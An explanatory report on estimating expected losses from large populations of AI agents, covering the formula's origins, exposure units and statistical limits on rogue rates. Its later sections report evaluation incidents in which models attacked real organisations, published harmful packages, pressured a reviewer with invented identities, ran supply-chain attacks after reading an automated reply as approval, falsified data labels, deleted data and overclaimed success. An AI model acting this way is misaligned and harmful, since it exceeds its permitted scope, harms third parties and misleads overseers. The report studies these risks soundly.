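# Expected losses from large populations of autonomous AI agents: how the estimates are built and what they leave out

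## How the basic calculation works and where it comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. It may send email, run code, change records or move money. A rogue agent is one that takes harmful actions its operator did not authorise, whether through error, through goals that differ from the operator's, or because an attacker has taken it over. As companies put agents to work in large numbers, insurers, economists and safety researchers have begun to ask how much harm to expect from a whole population of them in a year. A common first answer multiplies three numbers:

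expected loss = number of agents × rogue rate × damage per incident

The rogue rate is the probability that one unit of exposure produces a rogue agent. The unit may be a year of one agent's work, a single session or a single step, and the rate can't be interpreted without it. Damage per incident is the average loss across incidents in which an agent goes rogue, not across all agents, most of which do no harm.

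Suppose there are 1,000,000 agents, that 0.1% of them go rogue in a year, and that each rogue agent does $10,000 of damage. These numbers are pure invention, picked because they are round. The working has two lines:

- 1,000,000 agents × 0.1% a year = 1,000 rogue agents a year
- 1,000 rogue agents × $10,000 each = $10,000,000 a year

Averaged over the whole population, the expected loss is $10 per agent per year. This figure is easy to confuse with the $10,000 of damage per incident. Anyone who did so would apply the rogue rate twice and get an expected loss of $10,000 for the entire population.

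### What an expected loss is

An expected loss is the average of all the possible total losses in a period, weighted by their probabilities. In principle, one calculates it for a year by listing every possible total, multiplying each by its probability and adding up the results. The three-factor product is a shortcut to that average.

In 1974 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management*, a handbook for people who ran federal computer centres. As an example, it estimates the yearly loss from power failures at an imaginary centre. A one-hour delay costs the centre $3,000 and has a yearly probability of 0.75. The figures are $21,000 and 0.31 for four hours, $67,000 and 0.10 for eight hours, and $260,000 and 0.09 for a full day. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives an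 annual loss expectancy of $38,860.

The expected loss of $38,860 a year is an average, and no outage on the list costs that amount. A year with only the one-hour failure costs $3,000, while a year with the day-long failure costs at least $260,000. The day-long failure happens in roughly one year out of eleven and accounts for about 60% of the expected loss. The average is therefore a sensible annual budget over many years, but a poor forecast for any particular year.

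Whether $10 million is a good forecast of the million agents' losses in a given year depends on facts that the three inputs leave out. If the agents fail independently and every incident costs exactly $10,000, the yearly count of rogue agents has a standard deviation of about 32 around its mean of 1,000, and losses fall between $9 million and $11 million in nearly every year. But a fault shared by many agents could cause no losses in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which gives the same expected loss of $10 million a year.

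An expected loss is also different from a worst-case loss. In another example from the 1974 handbook, a minor fire costs $97,000 and has a 10% chance of happening in a year, so the expected annual loss is $9,700. A fire that destroys the computer centre's building costs $6,685,000 but has a 0.05% chance, so the expected loss is $3,342, about a third as much. Ranking the fires this way may be fine for deciding what to spend on extinguishers each year, but it is a bad guide to whether the agency could survive.

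Surveys of experts often report another kind of number, the probability that harm will pass a threshold. CFO Dive described a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, based on estimates from 272 AI experts, that put the odds of rogue or weaponised AI causing "catastrophic harm" by 2030 at 10%. Its examples of such harm were a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Turning this probability into an expected loss would require knowing how far past the threshold the bad outcomes go, as well as the losses from everything that falls short of it.

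### Insurance, computer security and bank credit

The formula comes from insurance, where insurers have long estimated claims by multiplying the number they expect (frequency) by the average cost of each (severity). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose contributors include insurers, academics and people from AI companies, base their scheme for pricing AI agent cover on the same calculation, written as severity × probability × usage. Their premium formula then multiplies the expected loss by adjustments for the system's design, the sector it works in and the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once, and divides the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin. With every adjustment set to 1 and a margin of 10%, the invented $10 million expected loss would give a premium of about $11.1 million. The adjustment for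 shared causes is a separate term because the expected loss does not capture that risk, and Trout and colleagues regard it as the most uncertain part of the price.

Computer security practitioners adopted the idea in the 1970s. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), which credits its procedure to Robert Courtney of IBM, defines an annual loss exposure as the estimated impact of an event in dollars times its estimated frequency per year. (Security practitioners now usually say "annualised loss expectancy".) The bureau held that estimates within an order of magnitude were good enough in most cases, and it supplied a table in which both inputs move in steps of ten. In the million-agent example, a thousand incidents a year is about 2.7 a day, almost midway between the table's steps for "once per day" and "10 times per day", so the answer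 is either $3 million or $30 million depending on which way one rounds. That tenfold difference was tolerable for the bureau's purpose of helping managers decide which safeguards were worth their cost, but it would be much less tolerable in a headline.

The 1974 handbook also describes where the method works badly. Losses from power failures are easy to estimate because both the odds and the cost are on record somewhere. Losses from human acts are hard to estimate, since "there is no easy way to estimate probability of occurrence". For example, the handbook puts the yearly loss from fraud by tampering with three payment programs at $155,000, acknowledges that this might look improbable, and shows how revising the assumptions could lower it to $20,000. Rogue agents seem closer to fraud than to power failures, because there are few past incidents to count and some of the harm comes from people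 who intend it.

In banking the formula has a different third factor:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure at default is how much the borrower owes when the loan fails, and loss given default is the fraction of it that the bank never gets back. For a $200,000 loan with a 2% chance of default in the year and 40% lost on default, the expected loss is $1,600. Bank regulation builds on this calculation. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes an approach in which banks may, under conditions, use their own measures of the drivers of credit risk to calculate their capital. The Basel II rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, require banks using that approach to compare their total expected losses with the provisions they have set aside. Banks hold capital separately,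 to cover the gap between the expected loss and the loss in a very bad year. An expected-loss figure for AI agents, given alone, doesn't show how large that gap could be.

### The credit formula applied to agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carried the credit formula over to AI agents term by term. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph, dated 22 August 2026, is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Fed. Their version reads:

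expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The unit is an episode, one bounded stretch of work such as a single customer session. The probability of harmful action takes the place of the probability of default, and Nagaraj and Lee calculate it from a small hazard at each consequential step. Severity, the magnitude of the harm times the share that is not undone, takes the place of loss given default. That share depends on the chance of detecting the action in time and the chance of repairing it once detected. If monitoring catches 80% of bad payments in time and the bank recovers 75% of those (invented figures again), 60% of the harm is recoverable and 40% remains. Blast radius, which is the records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach, takes the place of exposure. It should include permissions the agent doesn't normally use, because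 an attacker may activate them.

Placed side by side, the formulas differ mostly in where they put the count.

| Field | How many | How likely | How costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of agents | number of agents | rogue rate | damage per incident |
| Insurance | usage | probability per unit of use | severity |
| Computer security | inside the frequency | frequency per year | impact in dollars |
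| Bank credit | added up loan by loan | probability of default | loss given default × exposure at default |
| One agent, one episode | left out | probability of harmful action | severity × blast radius |

Severity and blast radius together correspond to damage per incident. The identity does not include the number of agents because it describes a single episode. The total for a population is found by multiplying by the number of episodes.

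Nagaraj and Lee think the structure of the calculation carries over from banking, but that multiplying separately estimated averages is risky when an attack can raise all three factors at once. They also doubt that harm from agents should be measured in a single unit. An agent might leak credentials, misdirect a payment and break a rule in one session, and in their view a fixed conversion rate between such harms hides a value judgement. The bureau had faced the same question in 1979 and chose dollars, arguing that nobody had found a better common denominator and that courts use money to compensate even for mental anguish. Both positions seem defensible. Dollar totals can at least be compared with one another, as long as the reader knows that somebody had to put a price on the leaked records.

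Nagaraj and Lee's other, more fundamental objection is that some harms are irreversible. A bank can hold money against bad loans because money replaces money, but no reserve brings back a stolen dataset or a deleted system. For irreversible harms, they want prevention to take the role that capital plays in a bank. The expected-loss formula can still assign these harms a monetary value, but it cannot show that money won't repair them.

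The monograph's many numbers are all illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to show the effects they wanted to study and calibrated none of them to a real deployment. They ask readers to take the figures "as existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts".

### A published estimate

Complete calculations that end in a dollar total are found only on the web. One example is Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026), an article whose byline the site labels fictional, adding that its new articles name the AI model that wrote them. The article is not an authoritative source, but it shows each step of the method. It multiplies the number of sessions by the rate of escapes and the average damage per escape. The rate is three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or 1 in 47,002, from the AI company Anthropic's review of cybersecurity tests in which its models attacked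 real organisations by mistake. The damage figure is $4.88 million, which the article attributes to IBM as the average cost of a data breach. At 1,000 sessions a day, the article estimates about 8 escapes and $39 million in losses a year. At 100,000 sessions a day, the estimate is 777 escapes and $3.8 billion, and at 10 million it is 77,655 escapes and $379 billion.

The arithmetic is right apart from rounding. A rate of 1,000 sessions a day gives 7.8 escapes a year, and the $39 million comes from rounding that up to 8 before multiplying. The three totals are one result at different scales, because each scenario has a hundred times as many sessions as the one before and all three use the same expected loss of about $104 per session. The smallest scenario is close to the testing that produced the data, which ran 141,006 sessions in half a year, or about 780 a day. The other two assume the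 same loss per session for quite different kinds of sessions, which is hard to believe for a session that drafts a memo.

The article's caveats support the same conclusion. The sessions were tests of offensive hacking without a normal product's safeguards, and the incidents resulted from a partner mistakenly leaving internet connections open. If ordinary work were a hundred times safer, the middle scenario would fall from 777 incidents to about 8, and its cost from $3.8 billion to about $38 million. Nobody has measured the rate for ordinary work, which could also be higher where agents have legitimate network access. IBM's figure of $4.88 million per breach is an assumption even for the three incidents that happened, because it averages over every type of breach, no breach cost data specific to AI agents exist, and the disclosures leave open whether the attacked companies suffered material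 harm.

Researchers have been more reluctant to multiply the terms into a total. Trout and colleagues give the formula and explain how an insurer might estimate each term, but compute no total. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the expected loss per session or transaction into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. A rogue rate of 0.1%, for example, might reflect a 1% failure rate and safeguards that stop nine failures in ten, in which case removing the safeguards would raise the rogue rate to 1%. Srivastava says that this breakdown is not a validated forecasting model, and that anyone who uses it must disclose shared causes of failure and heavy tails (rare losses far above the average). Li, in *The New Liability Surface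 of AI Agents*, published in the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, also calls the pricing of this exposure unsettled, because agents leave a thin audit trail and do not behave the same way twice.

### Two meanings of "cascading"

Writers often warn that losses will cascade, but they use the word in two senses. In one, a rogue agent corrupts or misleads other agents, which then go rogue too. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* is close to this sense when it locates the danger in a "cascade effect" among millions or billions of interacting agents. In the other, the damage agents have done leads to further losses in the economy, through customers, lenders and frightened buyers. Trout and colleagues discuss both, writing of cascading multi-agent disasters and separately estimating that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage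 could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

Multiplying the three numbers leaves out rogue behavior that spreads between agents and losses that spread beyond the direct victim, unless the input estimates already include them. A rogue rate measured on agents that work alone counts only the agents that go wrong by themselves, and a damage figure taken from the victim's repair bill omits losses to anyone else. In the invented example, 1,000 rogue agents each cause $10,000 of direct damage, so the expected loss is $10 million. If each of them turns one more agent rogue and the spread then stops, there are 2,000 incidents and the expected loss is $20 million. If instead no agent affects another, but every dollar of direct damage costs somebody else another dollar, the expected loss is also $20 million, from 1,000 incidents at $20,000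 each. Isolating the agents from one another would prevent the extra $10 million in the first case but not in the second.

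## Counting agents, sessions and steps

The first of the three factors depends on what counts as one agent. Suppose a retailer licenses one customer-service agent and runs 20 copies of it. Together the copies handle 5,000 customer sessions a day, and in each session the agent starts two sub-agents, one to look up the order and one to prepare the refund. The retailer has one agent if we count licensed products, 20 if we count running copies, 5,000 a day if we count sessions, and 10,000 a day if we count sub-agents.

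All of these counts are correct, and there is no standard for choosing among them. Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, notes that agentic systems have no agreed definition and that new features keep making old ones obsolete. An expected-loss calculation can use any of the counts as its exposure unit, as long as the rogue rate is measured per that same unit.

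### Forecasts and current counts

The best-known forecasts come from two market-research firms, IDC and Gartner. Microsoft sponsored an IDC forecast dated May 2025. Microsoft's *Agent Readiness Framework*, a presentation for companies that plan to use agents, gives the forecast total and its source but not the method. Microsoft used the same number when it launched agent-tracking software, and Carrier Management (2025) described the agents being counted as "automating office work". A company that sells such software has an interest in there being many agents, which is a reason to want the method, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

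IDC later built its own model, which covers "actively deployed" agents of four types: those inside existing applications, standalone products, agents that staff assemble with little or no code, and agents that developers build from scratch for one customer. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) names the model and describes this scope but doesn't give the data or assumptions. Perilli (2026) repeated the model's totals in a set of IDC slides, *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, and a Chinese-language IDC article from about the start of 2026 extends the forecast to 2030.

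Gartner has forecast the number of agents in a large company and the number in the world. InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) reports that the forecast for large companies is based on several surveys and on usage data. *These are Gartner’s top strategic predictions* (Gibson, 2026) reports the worldwide forecast.

| Forecast | What it counts | Number | Year |
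|---|---|---|---|
| IDC for Microsoft | AI agents | 1.3 billion | 2028 |
| IDC, December 2025 | active agents worldwide | over 1 billion | 2029 |
| IDC, early 2026 | active agents worldwide | 2.2 billion | 2030 |
| Gartner, in InfoCom | agents in one large company | up to 150,000 | 2028 |
| Gartner, in Gibson | autonomous agents made by people, companies and governments | over 10 billion | 2030 |

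IDC's forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other. In the later one, the number of active agents starts at 28.6 million in 2025 and grows by an average of 139% a year, which at a steady pace would give about 390 million in 2028. The forecast that Microsoft sponsored has 1.3 billion in that year, more than three times as many. At the invented example's $10 of expected loss per agent per year, the expected annual loss would be $3.9 billion under the later forecast and $13 billion under the Microsoft-sponsored one, even with the same assumptions about rogue rates and damage.

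Gartner's world total for 2030 is about four and a half times IDC's. Some of the difference may arise because Gartner includes agents made by private individuals and governments, while IDC's four types cover agents in businesses.

The estimates for 2025 are much further apart. Gartner estimated that a large company had about 15 agents. At that rate, the world's 2,000 largest companies would have 30,000 in total, roughly a thousandth of IDC's 28.6 million. It seems more likely that Gartner and IDC were counting different things than that nearly all agents were in smaller firms. IDC includes agents built into ordinary business software, which it describes as currently the most widely used type of agent, and a company could have thousands of those without listing any as its own.

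Surveys of current use don't establish how many agents there are. In an IDC survey reported in IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026), 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents by July 2026, in an average of 11 production workflows. A workflow might use one agent or several hundred, and one agent might serve all 11 workflows. Mohanty, writing in March 2026, expected "hundreds of thousands, if not millions" of agents to be interacting with people and each other by the end of 2027. Read literally, that is fewer than IDC estimates were already active in 2025.

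IDC also estimates that agents carried out 44 billion tasks in 2025 and forecasts that they will carry out 415 trillion in 2030. Per agent, that is a rise from about 1,500 tasks a year to about 187,000. If each agent carries a fixed risk per year, the expected loss grows 77-fold, in line with the number of agents, but if each task carries a fixed risk, it grows about 9,400-fold. The choice of exposure unit, agents or tasks, therefore changes the forecast by a factor of about 120, which is more than any of the disagreements over the worldwide number of agents.

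The activity figures also need some caution. IDC puts the agents' consumption in 2025 at 0.0005 "PetaTokens", or 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes). Spread over 44 billion tasks, this is about 11 tokens per task, barely enough for a short instruction. Either one of the figures is a misprint, or "task" and "token" don't have their usual meanings here.

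### From risk per step to risk per agent

A count of steps is often closer to the source of the risk than a count of agents, because each step is another opportunity to do harm. Let h be the probability that an agent goes rogue at one step, and T the number of steps it takes. If h is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the probability that the agent goes rogue at least once follows in three lines:

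- The probability that one step goes safely is 1 − h.
- The probability that all T steps go safely is (1 − h)^T.
- The probability that at least one does not is P = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

The table below works this out for h = one in a million and applies the result to a million agents, assuming each agent that goes rogue causes $10,000 of damage.

| Steps per agent per year | h × T | P | Rogue agents a year | Expected loss |
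|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% | 9,950 | $99.5 million |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 95,200 | $952 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 632,000 | $6.3 billion |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000% | almost 100% | almost 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

The invented rogue rate of 0.1% a year therefore corresponds to agents that take 1,000 steps a year, with a one-in-a-million risk of going rogue at each step.

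Under this formula, each further step adds slightly less to the probability of failure than the one before, because it can only produce an agent's first failure if all the earlier steps went safely. The probability therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of steps at first and then levels off. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 very nearly doubles it, while going from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 raises it from 63% to 86%.

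An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the harm from long chains of actions as "the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps in the chain". This is the h × T column, which approximates P well when the result is small. At 10,000 steps it overstates P by about half a percent of its value. At a million steps it gives a probability of 100%, although more than a third of the agents would have no incident during the year.

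The assumption of a constant h may well be wrong. Mohanty worries that a mistake early in a chain can compound, which would make later steps riskier than earlier ones. Suppose the risk is one in a million for each of the first 1,000 steps and three in a million for each of the next 1,000. The risk over all 2,000 steps is then about 0.4%, four times the risk over the first 1,000. The probability grows more than proportionally here only because h rises, and one would need data from long runs to know whether it does so in practice. If most of the risk comes from a few badly configured agents, however, P levels off sooner than the formula predicts.

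IDC's task figures show how much the number of steps can matter. If each task counts as one step with a one-in-a-million risk, then at 1,500 tasks a year 0.15% of agents go rogue, and the expected loss from a million agents is $15 million. At 187,000 tasks a year, 17% go rogue, and the expected loss from the same million agents is $1.7 billion. Agents might become safer over those five years, but the risk per task would have to fall by a factor of more than a hundred to keep the expected loss at $15 million.

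### Multiplying a rate by the wrong count

Most rates measured in tests are per session or per attempt, but most published counts are of agents. Suppose a test finds that 0.1% of sessions produce a rogue agent, and each of the million agents in the standing example runs 500 sessions a year. There are then 500 million sessions, 500,000 of which go wrong, and the expected loss is $5 billion. Multiplying the rate by the number of agents instead gives 1,000 incidents and $10 million, figures that look plausible but are too low by a factor of 500.

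It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and multiply a yearly rate per agent by a number of sessions. If 0.1% is the rate per agent per year, as in the original example, multiplying it by 500 million sessions gives an expected loss of $5 billion instead of the correct $10 million. The web estimate based on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests at least avoids this mistake, because it multiplies a rate per session by a number of sessions.

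Another method is to convert the risk per session into a yearly risk per agent, then multiply by the number of agents. With a risk of 0.1% per session and 500 independent sessions, the per-step formula gives 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so about 394,000 of the million agents go rogue at least once in the year. This is fewer than the 500,000 rogue sessions because some agents go rogue more than once. Which number to use depends on what operators do after an incident. The expected loss is $5 billion if they restart the agent each time, but $3.9 billion if they permanently retire it after its first incident.

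Counting agents can also mislead when they run for different lengths of time. A sub-agent that runs for ten minutes accounts for only 1/52,560 of an agent-year, so a million of them add up to about 19 agent-years. At a rogue rate of 0.1% per agent-year and $10,000 per incident, their expected loss is about $190. Counting each sub-agent as a full agent-year would put it at $10 million. Motor insurers avoid this mistake by counting car-years, so a car insured for one month counts as a twelfth of a car-year. Time is a less reliable measure for agents than for cars, because a sub-agent may take as many steps in ten minutes as an office assistant takes in a week. Where logs of individual steps exist, a rate per step is better.

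### Idle and restricted agents

Even a count in the right unit can include many agents that add little to the exposure. An agent that nobody has used since its first demonstration is counted but takes no steps. A read-only agent can't delete a database or send a payment, although it may still leak what it reads. An agent that has to ask a person before every important action may not meet the definition of an agent used here.

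The large forecasts probably include many agents with limited autonomy. InfoCom reports that Gartner does not expect full autonomy within two years and thinks people will stay in the process, mainly for security and governance. One current use it mentions is summarising documents for employees. IDC expects the most common type by 2030 to be agents that staff assemble with little or no code. Agents built from scratch for one customer are the least common, but they often handle a company's most valuable and sensitive work. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many agents could do serious damage.

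A weighted count deals with this by comparing each agent to a fully active one with broad access. The weight can reflect an agent's activity (such as the number of steps it takes), its access (such as the money and records it can reach), or both. Suppose that of the million agents in the standing example, 600,000 are idle, 300,000 are read-only and 100,000 are busy with broad access. If idle agents get a weight of 0, read-only agents 0.05 and busy ones 1, the weighted count is 15,000 + 100,000 = 115,000. These weights, like the example's other figures, are invented. If the 0.1% rogue rate and the $10,000 of damage describe busy agents with broad access, the expected loss is $1.15 million a year instead of $10 million. With a read-only weight of 0.2, the loss would be $1.6 million, so a rough guess at the weight is good enough in this case.

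The weights should not be used if the 0.1% is already an average over all million agents, including idle ones. Idle agents have already lowered that rate, so weighting the count would adjust for them twice and make the result too low.

Weighting also can't account for agents missing from the list. InfoCom relays a warning from Gartner that employees who can't use approved tools are likely to turn to unapproved ones, so management knows less about what is running and what data it can reach. Nobody will have restricted those agents either. If 50,000 of them are busy and have broad access, they would add 5% to the raw count of a million, but raise the weighted count from 115,000 to 165,000 and the expected loss by 43%.

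## Estimating how often agents go rogue

A rogue rate of 0.1% a year combines failures with different causes. In some, an agent tries to do what its operator wants but makes a mistake, such as deleting the live copy of a database instead of the test copy. Others come from misalignment, where an agent oversteps a limit because the limit keeps it from completing its task. This category would also include an agent pursuing a goal of its own. In the rest, an attacker takes over the agent, often by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read (prompt injection).

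Each cause has its own unit of exposure. Errors increase with the number of tasks an agent does. Overstepping depends on how often the agent meets an obstacle, such as a refused permission or a problem it can't solve by legitimate means. Takeovers depend on how often hostile text reaches the agent, which attackers control. The table splits the invented rate of 0.1% a year among the three causes, and the split is also invented.

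| Cause | Occasions per agent per year | Chance of going rogue each time | Yearly rate | Rogue agents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 1,000 tasks | 1 in 2,500,000 | 0.04% | 400 |
| Misaligned pursuit | 20 obstacles | 1 in 50,000 | 0.04% | 400 |
| Takeover | 2 attacks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 200 |

Adding the three rates is accurate enough while they are small, because hardly any agent fails in two ways in the same year. If attackers triple their attempts, takeovers rise from 200 to 600 and the expected loss rises from $10 million to $14 million. If instead a new model is half as likely to overstep when blocked, the expected loss falls to $8 million. Calculating either change requires knowing the separate rates, not just their total of 0.1%.

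The data also have to come from different sources. Logs of ordinary work show errors, but few contain a determined attack. Attack tests measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how often anyone tries one. Agents rarely overstep in easy tasks, so researchers look for overstepping in hard ones, and the best-known numbers come from cybersecurity tests.

### The origin of 1 in 47,002

The web estimate described earlier took its rate from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had checked its own records because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face.

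The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had internet access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular. In three of the exercises, a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its public models were off, but the models had their normal safety training.

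The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly concluding that the public package registry was part of the simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

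Anthropic reviewed the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents took place in six of these runs, because four runs attacked the same company. A rate per run should count all six, which makes it 1 in 23,501 instead of 1 in 47,002. A loss estimate can use the count of three if the damage figure is the cost to one organisation, or six if it is the cost of one run, in which case the losses of the company attacked four times must be divided among those four runs.

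On 9 September Anthropic announced a fourth incident, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates to January 2026. The first review had missed a set of test sessions, so its total of 141,006 and its count of three incidents were both too low. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), it confirmed the four known incidents and found no others as serious. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that one outside partner had built all four evaluations.

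Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. That is about 2,600 times lower than 1 in 47,002, even though the number of incidents has gone up, because most of the 481 million transcripts presumably had no chance of producing such an incident. For an operator who leaves a connection open by mistake, the relevant rate is the one among runs in which the internet really was open, which is at least 1 in 47,002 and probably much higher.

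It is also debatable which of the three causes explains these incidents. In July Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. By September, Mynavi News reports, it had identified biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (continuing a task even though harm may follow) in the models' behaviour. The September view seems to fit Opus 4.7 better, since that model carried on after recognising a real target. If the open connection was the whole cause, the rate applies only where operators make the same mistake, but a tendency to explain away evidence would be present wherever the model is used.

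### Confidence intervals for rare events

Even with an undisputed count, three incidents are too few to pin down a rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The exact interval for three incidents in 141,006 runs comes from two questions:

- How high would the rate have to be for three or fewer incidents to be a 2.5% fluke? High enough to expect 8.77 incidents, or 1 in about 16,000 runs.
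- How low would it have to be for three or more incidents to be a 2.5% fluke? Low enough to expect 0.62 incidents, or 1 in about 228,000 runs.

The top of the interval is about 14 times the bottom. In the web estimate's scenario of 100,000 sessions a day, the 777 escapes a year become a range of 160 to 2,270, and the $3.8 billion becomes a range of $0.8 billion to $11 billion. These ranges reflect only the chance variation in a count of three incidents. Uncertainty about the damage figure, or about whether test sessions resemble the sessions in the forecast, would widen them further.

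The calculation also assumes that the incidents were independent, which they weren't. All three happened in one partner's environments because of the same kind of configuration mistake, so it may be more accurate to count them as one event. With a single event, the top of the 95% interval is 220 times the bottom.

A count of zero is informative too, as long as one knows the number of runs. Let p be the chance of an incident in one run and n the number of independent runs:

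- The probability of no incidents at all is (1 − p)^n.
- The highest rate that the zero leaves plausible is the p for which this probability is 5%.
- The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians know this as the rule of three. (It gives a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is nearer 3.7/n.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could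 still be as high as 1 in 6,700. If the million agents in the standing example went rogue at that rate per session, and each had 500 sessions a year, about 7% of them would go rogue in a year and the expected loss would be over $700 million. Showing that the yearly rate is below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million sessions without an incident.

The limit also depends on which runs are counted in n. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of four frontier models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in such research. A run that ends in an early refusal barely tests whether the model would sabotage the work, so counting it in n would make the limit look tighter than it is.

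### Higher rates in other cybersecurity tests

On 28 July 2026, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to tests of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

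The conditions made such behaviour more likely than it would be in a public product. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved with the correct instructions. OpenAI notes in its account of the runs that the prompt listed what was in and out of scope but did not specify how the agents could use the internet.

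The 8.2% also depends on how many times AISI ran each model. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) and Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 (21%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with any rate up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the range of 4% to 15%.

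AISI later built a simulation based on incidents of this kind, in which other language models simulated the internet and the tested models had no access to real systems. The classifiers were again turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

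Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. According to the system card, it sometimes went ahead even after recognising that the reply was automated. AISI classes the attacks as unsanctioned, though the vague reply is arguably partly to blame.

Small changes in an agent's instructions can affect how often it goes rogue more than the choice of model does. OpenAI reports that in AISI's evaluation, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out using the internet more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different versions of the evaluation.

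The rate also depends on the definition of misbehaviour. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI figures for attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests, which include anything a model does in pursuit of its goal that is outside the permitted scope or expressly forbidden. The rate was 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's cybersecurity tests have produced rates of 2.9%, 6.3% and 12.6% for Sol alone.

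### Rates for everyday work

The closest thing to a rate for everyday work comes from tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI took 54,218 of these tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and an AI monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

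Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). The 95% intervals are about 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Flags at severity 1 or 2, for faults such as overclaiming success, were far more common, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Counting all flags of severity 1 or above would raise Astra's rate more than 200-fold, and the average damage per incident should be correspondingly lower.

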